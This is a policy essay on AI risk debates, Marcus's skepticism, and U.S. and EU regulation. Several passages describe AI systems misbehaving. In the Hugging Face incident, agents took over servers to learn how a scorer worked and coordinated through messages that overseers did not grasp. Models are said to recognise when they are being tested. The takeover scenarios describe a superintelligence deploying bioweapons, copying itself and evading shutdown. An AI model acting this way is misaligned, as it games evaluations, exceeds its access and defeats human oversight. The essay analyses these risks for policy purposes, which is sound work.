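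The condition about current techniques is more useful to skeptics. If Marcus is right that LLMs will not lead to AGI, the book's conclusion might not apply to the machines that do. But he would have to show that the new methods were easier to control. He thinks deterministic AI would be, but a deterministic program can pursue a badly specified goal just as persistently as an LLM.

A Lawfare reviewer considered the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Timelines affect how long people have to work on alignment and what else happens in the meantime. They matter much less to whether an overthrow would succeed, the question on which Marcus most clearly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares.

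### Why Marcus doubts extinction

Marcus signed the pause letter in March 2023 but not the one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction" that Altman and many others signed two months later. In an interview that June, published in the Taipei Times, he said that the existential threat could be "overblown" and that he was not very worried about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete".

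Marcus reasonably asked how an AI would overcome its disadvantage, since humans currently control the power stations and the chip factories. People who fear extinction often reply that nobody can predict how a much cleverer opponent would win, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But this comparison assumes that humans and the AI would start with equal resources, as chess players do.

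Since 2025 Marcus has relied instead on the argument that humans are too dispersed, diverse and resilient for machines to wipe out. He made it in his Times Literary Supplement review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and again in the boycott essay of September 2026, where he wrote that people would fight back if machines tried to take over, and might suffer casualties but would not be annihilated. He still saw some value in the book, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* he introduced the review with the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

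None of this depends on when AGI arrives, so a breakthrough that shortened Marcus's timeline would not by itself raise his p(doom) much. He discusses dates mainly when other people give them. The day after the boycott essay, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, responded to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the companies believed.

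The argument from resilience is strongest for disasters that nobody directs. A natural pandemic may miss remote islands and spare resistant people, but an intelligent attacker could plan for both. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a superintelligence secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them, and then sends drones after people in bunkers and submarines.

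The drones are important to the story because the diseases alone could leave survivors. If each of 12 diseases killed 90 percent of people, and surviving one did not make anyone more likely to survive another, probably nobody out of 8 billion would be left. But a sealed bunker protects against all 12, and if only 1 person in 100,000 had one, 80,000 people would survive. Marcus is right that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, and that a single outbreak or war probably wouldn't do it. His argument is weaker against an enemy that keeps trying. He also assumes that people could put up a serious fight, which is plausible against machines of roughly human ability but much less so against a superintelligence.

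Humanity could also survive but permanently lose control. Millions of people descended from the Aztecs are alive today, but the Aztec empire fell in 1521 and never recovered. If an AI took over the world for good and left a billion people alive, that would still be an existential catastrophe, though not extinction. Humanity's resilience, which is a good reason to doubt extinction, is therefore a poor reason to doubt a permanent takeover.

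Marcus says his p(doom) is low and his p(dystopia) high. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which Marcus thinks is unlikely, but Ord's definition also includes a dystopia that nobody could ever escape. Most of Marcus's examples, such as AI-generated pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, are disasters that humanity could recover from. But in the June 2023 interview he also worried that people who won elections through disinformation might change the rules and make democracy very hard to sustain. If they succeeded everywhere and for good, his dystopia would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

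### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued about extinction in public letters and essays. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers debates a spectator sport, but maintained that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

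One of Pinker's objections is that people who fear extinction treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can't know things about the world that nobody has observed or tested.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument doesn't depend on anything so mysterious. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and later models will be more intelligent still. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a convincing reason to think this will happen just below human ability.

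Alexander also pointed to Pinker's record of predictions about AI. Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two, and in 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not fix such failures. In 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Alexander does think there is something like a general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. The pattern in AI is only moderate evidence for a single underlying ability, because companies have given each generation more computing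 power and more data on nearly everything, so its scores would tend to rise together even without one. The best models of late 2026 also remain very uneven across skills.

Pinker's poor forecasts are a good reason not to trust him about when AI will surpass people. They are a weaker reason to dismiss his view of what it could do afterwards, because his point about knowledge still has some force. A model could prove the Riemann hypothesis by reasoning and checking its work, but it can't find out how a new virus spreads without experiments. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than human scientists and might persuade people to run them, but they would still take time, and somebody might notice them.

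The two also disagree about whether AI would seek power. Pinker discussed the question in a November podcast interview, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The usual argument for extinction risk rests only on the premise that power is useful for most goals, not on the premise that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. The attack on Hugging Face is a small real example. The agents took over servers to learn how a scorer worked, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they valued control for its own sake.

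Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and notes that 2027 was about six weeks away. Alexander has put the chance that AI kills everyone at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. Because that estimate also covers all later years, it should barely change if 2027 passes without catastrophe.

Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins's satirical summary of the dispute, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). He made a related complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), accusing people who warn of extinction of reasoning abstractly from one dubious assumption to the next. If an argument has five steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 33 percent likely, which is the top of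 Alexander's range. If each step is 50 percent likely, the conclusion is only 3 percent likely. Fairly modest disagreements about the steps can therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the conclusion.

That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not a reason to treat the risk as negligible. Even a 3 percent chance, the lower figure, would be enormous for an event that killed everyone. Pinker can fairly argue that several steps are much less likely than 50 percent, but that argument also relies on estimates.

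Many researchers share some of Alexander's concern. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it doesn't show that they can estimate the risk well. It also combines extinction and disempowerment, which Marcus's argument from resilience treats separately.

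Robbins also reports that Pinker takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that humans produce, while Alexander expects people to hand control to the machines. So they disagree partly about human behavior, and Pinker could be right about the limits of intelligence but still wrong about what people will do.

### Dangers that do not wait for AGI

AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without taking over. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without necessarily causing one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

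Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described several ways existing AI could lead to larger dangers. An arms race over AI could raise tensions between nuclear powers and encourage developers to neglect safety. Recommendation algorithms could spread misinformation and erode the trust that governments need in a pandemic. AI could help someone design a pathogen, and surveillance systems could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely.

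Marcus described a similar route in the June 2023 interview. In his scenario, somebody uses AI to cause chaos in financial markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. The AI is no more capable than a chatbot, and humans make all the fatal decisions. Marcus thought the scenario was serious but doubted that it would end in extinction.

Some routes matter more than others. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 1 in 1,000, so if AI doubled that risk, it would add about 0.1 percentage points. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so if AI raised that risk by 50%, it would add about 1.7 points. Someone who thinks AGI is far off but accepts Ord's figures should therefore worry most about AI increasing the risk from engineered pandemics.

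Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed these links as a hypothesis and did not measure them. They also left out most of AI's benefits, such as faster vaccine development, so they did not estimate whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. Since 2022, AI has affected elections less than many people feared, which slightly weakens the case for the misinformation route, but its progress in hacking has made a cyberattack between nuclear powers more worrying.

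The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a related danger, accumulative risk, from the decisive risk of a sudden takeover. In the accumulative scenario, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Swoboda and colleagues found a similar idea among experts who described AI risk as a slow-moving disaster.

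For example, if the world suffered five severe shocks in a century and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent collapse, the total risk would be about 0.5 percent. If weaker institutions raised the chance to 1 in 50 per shock, the total would be nearly 10 percent, about the same as the skeptic's risk from AGI in the first example. These figures are invented too, and nobody knows how close any society is to a point of no return.

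Accumulative risk challenges Marcus's confidence in human resilience because it would reduce that resilience over time. Geographic spread would still protect humanity from extinction, but it would not keep courts, hospitals or elections working. But gradual damage also gives people time to notice and repair it, and most societies that go through bad decades recover.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

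Critics can also accept that AI is dangerous without worrying much about superintelligence, by attributing the danger to familiar human frailties such as carelessness, greed and a willingness to believe hype. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI could pose an existential risk only in combination with such frailties, so reducing them would reduce the risk. Society has good reasons to do that anyway, so, the argument goes, it has little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligence.

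Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would prevent many harms, but doubt that it would be enough. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still create something dangerous when others combined their results. A defender could call that a failure of collective care, but "reduce frailty" is no longer useful advice if every possible mistake counts as frailty. And unlike with most technologies, people might not get a second chance after a serious error with superintelligence.

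The Hugging Face incident supports part of each side's case. Ordinary carelessness played a large part, but some of OpenAI's staff also failed to understand the agents' messages to one another. Someone who had thought about how AI agents might cooperate against their developers would have been more likely to recognize the danger, so studying far-fetched scenarios can help people avoid ordinary mistakes.

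Other critics think humanity would have many chances to stop a superintelligence. People could refuse to build it, as Pinker has recommended, or build it but not let it run the economy or have access to weapons. Blake Richards and several other AI researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to keep humans alive as long as it depended on them for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a murderous AI and turn it off, but by 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from misuse.

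Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into other systems. It could copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off, or become so important to power grids and banks that turning it off would do great damage. This reply assumes the abilities that Pinker doubts. It is also less convincing for a system that is only slightly more capable than people and still needs them to repair its data centers.

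At the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, people would not have to outwit one, but they would have to recognize that they were close and agree to stop. Both are difficult, since new abilities can appear unexpectedly and competition rewards companies that play down the danger. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

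Long timelines strengthen the argument from checkpoints. If AGI is 50 years away, governments will have many chances to change course, through elections, through treaties and after smaller accidents. But if AI companies automate their own research within a few years, several checkpoints could go by in the time it takes Congress to pass one law.

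## When to regulate, and which rules make sense on any timeline

Even if AGI is decades away, governments have to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change the technology's direction but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have organized their businesses and lives around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

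The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma." AI becomes more capable quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Collingridge dilemma describes a technology as it matures, but AI keeps returning to the uncertain early stage because companies release a more capable model every few months.

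Waiting may not settle the uncertainty. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is needed, in which case it prevents $10 billion of harm a year. Over ten years, there are four ways this could go:

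- If Congress passes the rule now and can never repeal it, the expected gain is $1 billion a year, or $10 billion in all.
- If Congress waits a year, learns whether the rule is needed and passes it only if it is, the expected gain is $21.6 billion (0.3 × 9 × 8).
- If Congress passes the rule now and repeals it after a year if it turns out to be useless, the expected gain is $22.6 billion.
- If Congress waits a year, learns nothing and then passes the rule for good, the expected gain is $9 billion.

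Waiting to regulate is a good policy only when laws are hard to repeal and time brings evidence. Laws are hard to repeal, but much of the evidence about AI is in the companies' own records, and outsiders may never see it unless a law requires disclosure. A rule that makes companies report serious failures would help legislators decide on other rules, so it makes little sense to wait for better evidence before passing it.

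### The comparison with social media

At a 2023 Senate hearing, Marcus said that the country had acted too slowly on social media and that bad decisions had become locked in. Senator Blumenthal made the same comparison. But that history also includes an example of Congress acting too early. In 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Legislators had message boards in mind, but courts read the law broadly, an industry grew up under its protection, and Congress has found it very hard to change. Nobody at the hearing was sure whether the law covered chatbots.

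The comparison also assumes that AI becomes entrenched the way social media did. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, whereas someone who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. With a single update, a company can change how its chatbot responds to suicidal users. If legislators regulate this late, they will have allowed avoidable harm, but they can still get the product fixed.

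Other decisions about AI are much harder to undo. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a hospital or power company that has rebuilt its operations around an AI agent may be unable to remove it quickly. The lesson of social media applies best to these decisions, and is a weaker reason to hurry every rule on Marcus's list.

### The case for waiting

Early rules can target the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with rules organized around a system's intended use. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and had no single intended use, so legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the bill, which luckily was still under negotiation.

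Rules also cost small firms more, relative to their size. A $2 million compliance bill is 20 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.02 percent for one that earns $10 billion. Legislators can reduce this burden by exempting small developers, as Marcus's 2023 plan largely did for small research releases. But an exemption based on size will also exempt a small company with a dangerous product.

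Large companies may even welcome a law that keeps out competitors, and they can afford to help write it. In September 2026 Hawley complained that AI executives were warning of the end of the world and asking for an antitrust exemption as a reward. Executives who want to slow down together have a legitimate reason to ask for one, because antitrust law can forbid competitors to coordinate. But the same exemption could help them divide up the market, and legislators can't easily tell which use the companies intend.

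Finally, delay deprives people of the benefits of better AI. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to a ban or a long pause, but has little relevance to incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which hardly delay development.

The arguments for waiting are strongest against rules that stop development or depend on technical details, and weakest against rules that produce information.

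### Which instruments need AGI to be near

| Instrument | How it works | Does it need AGI to be near? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | People harmed by AI can sue those responsible | No | Victims can trace the harm, and the company can pay |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell a regulator about serious failures | No | Companies notice failures and admit them |
| Transparency | Companies publish safety measures and test results | No | Somebody outside can use the information |
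| Outside testing | Independent experts examine a system | No | Behavior in tests predicts behavior in use |
| Safety case | A company must argue that its system is safe enough | No | Reviewers can spot a bad argument |
| Licensing | Nobody may build or release a system without permission | Not for mass-market products or hacking; yes if the only purpose is to control AGI | The regulator is competent, and few developers can evade it |
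| Compute threshold | Duties begin at a set amount of computing power | Not for light duties; largely for a pause or ban | More training computation means more capability |
| Temporary pause | Development or release stops until a condition is met | Not if the condition is reliability; yes if the aim is to gain time before AGI | People use the time well, and rivals also stop |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may ever build superintelligence | Only for its urgency | Officials can recognize superintelligence in advance, and no method will make it safe |

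Short timelines can still change how strict a rule should be. Someone who expects AGI in 2073 might be satisfied if companies reported serious incidents within a month, while someone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2028 would want reports within a day.

The rules also have to apply while models are being developed. The incidents of summer 2026 involved unreleased models, so a safety case required only just before release would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier call for scientifically based protocols for AI experiments, which would be more like the rules for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses than the rules for selling a drug.

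They also explain why companies don't adopt such protocols themselves. A company that slows down while another doesn't may lose for good, so both press ahead. This argument holds even if AGI is far away, as long as companies believe it is near. A rule that binds all of them would reduce the pressure.

### Why compute thresholds and bans depend on scaling

A regulator can't test a system that nobody has built yet. To stop a dangerous system in advance, it needs something it can measure before training begins, and the most convenient measure is the amount of computation. For a standard language model, this is roughly six operations for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside it) for each token, or fragment of text, in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version. Meta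 trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

A threshold on training computation is a good way to find dangerous systems if capability rises steadily with that computation, as people who believe in scaling expect. It works less well as other sources of progress become more important. Bengio and colleagues report that more computation in initial training still helps, but that gains increasingly come from techniques applied afterward, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A threshold that counts only initial training would miss those gains.

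Training methods also become more efficient. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in about two years by one that takes 10²⁵. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

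If Marcus is right that AGI needs a different design, a training threshold based on LLMs could fail to cover it, because a hybrid of the kind he favors might need much less training. The threshold would still cover enormous LLMs that, in his view, were never going to become AGI.

Thresholds are still a simple, useful way to decide who must file reports, because the companies that train the largest models usually have the most money, the most users and the most capable systems. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, its maker wastes some time on paperwork. Thresholds with harsher consequences depend more on capability increasing with scale. If a threshold triggers a ban, catching a harmless model stops useful research, and missing a dangerous one allows what the ban was meant to prevent.

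A ban on superintelligence has this problem even if the law defines superintelligence by ability. If officials waited for proof that a system met that definition, the system would already exist. To prevent it from being built, they would have to act on an earlier sign, probably either the size of the training run or worrying abilities in the previous model.

### What both sides endorsed in 2025

Kapoor and Narayanan tested how much of this depends on timelines by writing down what they and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, all supported. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the five together and wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The project grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few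 years and found none.

They disagreed greatly about what would come later. Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI," which can do virtually everything humans can do as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply, was 2030. Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that for at least the next 50 years people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs. They nevertheless agreed on these policies:

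- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end of it.
- The law should protect whistleblowers better, and give independent safety researchers a safe harbor (protection from legal action for good-faith work).
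- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow the industry and help evaluate models.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.
- Researchers should work both on aligning AI and on controls that would hold if alignment failed.

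According to Asterisk, all of them thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but they disagreed about whether controls would contain a superhuman one.

This is good evidence that these policies make sense on very different timelines, though six people who were willing to write together are not a random sample of the two sides. Agreement is also easier because the list barely covers penalties. It includes regular audits but doesn't specify whether a company that fails one must stop training. It also omits licensing, compute thresholds, pauses and bans, which are the instruments in the table that prevent a company from going ahead.

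Alongside the list, the group predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction was wrong within a year. But the list still holds up. AI's success in mathematics is no reason to withdraw protection from whistleblowers, and the case for audits during training looks stronger since the attack on Hugging Face.

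### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

Marcus's choices in September 2026 show how a skeptic might decide among the stricter forms of regulation. On September 3, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Marcus opposed it the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public. Marcus was responding to the announcement and to a post on X claiming that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States.

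The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a narrower pause but a very broad ban. Sanders and Casar proposed to pause only advanced AI, until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. They defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

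The summary would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence, because a system that only matches humans is AGI. It might even have covered existing models. By late 2026 the best ones matched or exceeded most people in mathematics, programming, hacking and many academic subjects, and a prosecutor could argue that this was a broad range. However, they still failed at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

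The bill's text, released on September 23, defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is closer to the usual meaning of the word. The section-by-section summary sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁵ training operations. Llama 3.1 used almost four times that many, and outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice the threshold. The pause would therefore stop companies from training new models on a scale they reached more than three years ago, not just the few largest projects.

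The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The length of the pause would depend largely on people other than the sponsors. Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by appointing officials to write weak rules.

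The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. This part of the ban depends least on timelines, because officials could test for each ability now. It could also be the most disruptive, since today's models can already deceive people. A test of whether a model can deceive at all would catch most chatbots, but one of whether it deceives its operators about something important might catch only a few.

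### How well Marcus's objections fit the bill

Marcus called a permanent, unilateral ban too broad and thought it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to compare AI with people, and that it would allow authoritarians to exploit the rules.

His objection about measurement still applies to the final text. Suppose officials list 100 cognitive tasks and find that a system beats people at 60 of them, which makes it superintelligent and therefore illegal. If they add 30 everyday chores that it does badly, it beats people at 60 of 130, or 46 percent, and becomes legal again. The system hasn't changed, so whoever writes the list decides what the law forbids. A hostile administration could use the list to shut down a company it disliked or protect one it favored.

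It is only partly fair to call Sanders and Casar's plan "unilateral", because it would also commit the country to seeking treaties and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But the pause and ban at home would not wait for other countries to agree. Anyone who thinks American companies are close to superintelligence will see a large risk in stopping first. If superintelligence is 50 years away, a delay of a few years matters less, though the country would still lose some of the ordinary benefits of better AI because of the pause.

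Marcus's complaint that the bill neglected current risks is the weakest of the four objections. It has some basis, since the sponsors' summary has nothing specific on bad medical advice, fraud or deepfakes. But the bill would have the agency supervise the removal of abilities such as unauthorized hacking, a problem companies had been dealing with in their own agents all summer.

He praised different wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. Aguirre's proposal would let companies keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. To build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, companies would have to show "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. They would have to make this safety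 case before development, and the proposal sets no compute threshold.

Marcus liked the incentive this would give companies to do better research. Under a permanent ban, better research wouldn't be enough, because only an act of Congress could lift the ban. If alignment remains unsolved, as both groups in the *Common Ground* article agreed it was, no company could honestly give high assurance about a much more capable system, so Aguirre's rule would work like a ban. But an authority could lift the restriction as soon as the science improved, so Marcus could accept the rule without deciding whether that would take 2 years or 40.

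### A pause, a boycott and lawsuits

Marcus was open to a temporary pause, perhaps even for several years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment. Six days after opposing the bill, he called for one. He wanted companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust, and to stop giving it access to the internet. In 2023 he had told Hawley that the focus should be on pausing deployment. Including development brings him closer to safety advocates, and it fits the evidence from the summer, when unreleased models caused the damage.

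Marcus's pause would end when AI became trustworthy and governments had better answers, whenever that was. Lifland wanted a pause mainly to gain time before AI companies automate their own research. New evidence that AGI was 30 years away would greatly weaken Lifland's reason for a pause but barely affect Marcus's. If companies made their agents dependable next year, Marcus would no longer have his reason for a pause, while Lifland might be even more worried.

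Marcus called for a boycott because he had lost faith in the government. He had been optimistic when he testified, but wrote that nothing substantial had been put to a vote since. In 2024 he had asked readers to boycott companies that didn't pay artists and writers. Now he wanted them to boycott generative AI in general, as a last resort. He thought the answer to worries about Chinese competition was a deal with China.

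The main attraction of a boycott is that it doesn't need Congress or an AGI forecast. But it is a poor substitute for the pause he wants, because customers can't inspect a laboratory or tell a company which experiments to stop. A boycott would affect dangerous testing only by reducing the money available for it, and only if large business customers joined in.

On September 17, Marcus argued that liability could not replace regulation, citing aviation, which has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services are subject to government standards, compliance checks, accident investigations and liability, and that AI should be subject to all four.

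Liability alone also isn't enough because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss from lawsuits is at most $100 million. If it considers only money, it will spend too little on precautions. This problem disappears for harms the company can pay for in full, provided that victims can prove who caused them.

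Marcus went too far when he wrote that liability would be pointless without the right regulation. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death without any new federal AI law. Liability can work reasonably well when a particular product harms an identifiable person, but it works badly for a catastrophe that no company could pay for, and for small harms spread over millions of people who may never know the cause. This doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, although liability's weakness in dealing with catastrophes matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

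### The law in late 2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it had done little to rein in the industry and that the proposed superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Marcus was slightly too harsh about the lack of votes, because in 2025 both chambers passed the Take It Down Act by huge margins. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It addresses one of the harms he described in *Taming Silicon Valley*, but it doesn't regulate how companies build or test AI.

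Several bills, none of which has become law, would go much further. U.S. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Companies that deployed an advanced system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A House bill of June 2026 would create a federal department for AI. AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on it since its introduction. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

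In June 2026, a White House executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, and in August the administration announced a framework for evaluating them but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice, because the government had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If so, the system lacks most of what makes licensing fair, since companies and the public can't see the standard and no statute explains how to meet it.

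States have done more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, grew out of the vetoed SB 1047. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* records that the state senate had passed it 37 to 0. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later training, which partly answers the objection that thresholds miss improvements made after initial training. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

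These laws may not last. That same month Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. A bill described in Quiver Quantitative's *Matsui and Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump Administration's AI Moratorium* would reverse the order. A June 2026 draft House bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax. A national standard could spare companies from following 50 sets of rules, but overriding state laws before a strong federal law exists would remove most of today's binding rules.

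The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the same threshold, but the consequences under the Act are much milder. Developers must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. They can also argue that their model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

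Measured against Marcus's 2023 proposals, the position is roughly this:

| Proposal | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Voluntary federal reviews | No approval needed, but developers must test the largest models |
| Safety case | California requires published safety plans, which nobody has to approve | Developers must document how they assess and reduce serious risks |
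| National agency | Bills only | An AI Office within the Commission |
| Licensing | None by statute | None |
| Watermarking | Required of large providers in California | Required by the AI Act |
| Audits and recall | No general power | The Commission can evaluate models and order a recall |
| Liability | Existing law, case by case | A new product liability directive covers software from December 9, 2026 |
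| Disclosure of training data | A summary, in California | A public summary |

There is still no global AI agency. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but it can't make rules. Marcus's remaining proposal is public funding for research on AI that can reason about human values, which depends more on government spending than on new laws.

Europe has therefore enacted some version of most of the list, and Congress almost none. The recall power is the closest match to what Marcus asked for. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. California requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. That gives officials some warning, but the law doesn't let them stop an experiment.

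## Whether skeptics and safety advocates can work together

Marcus and many safety advocates want some of the same laws, and Congress has passed almost none of them. They might have more influence if they campaigned together, but each side would have to help people it thinks are wrong about AI.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) urged people who worry about AI's present effects and people who worry about its long-term ones to work together through what legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people back the same policy for different reasons and leave the argument about reasons for later. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose supporters could agree on a list of rights without having to agree on why people had them.

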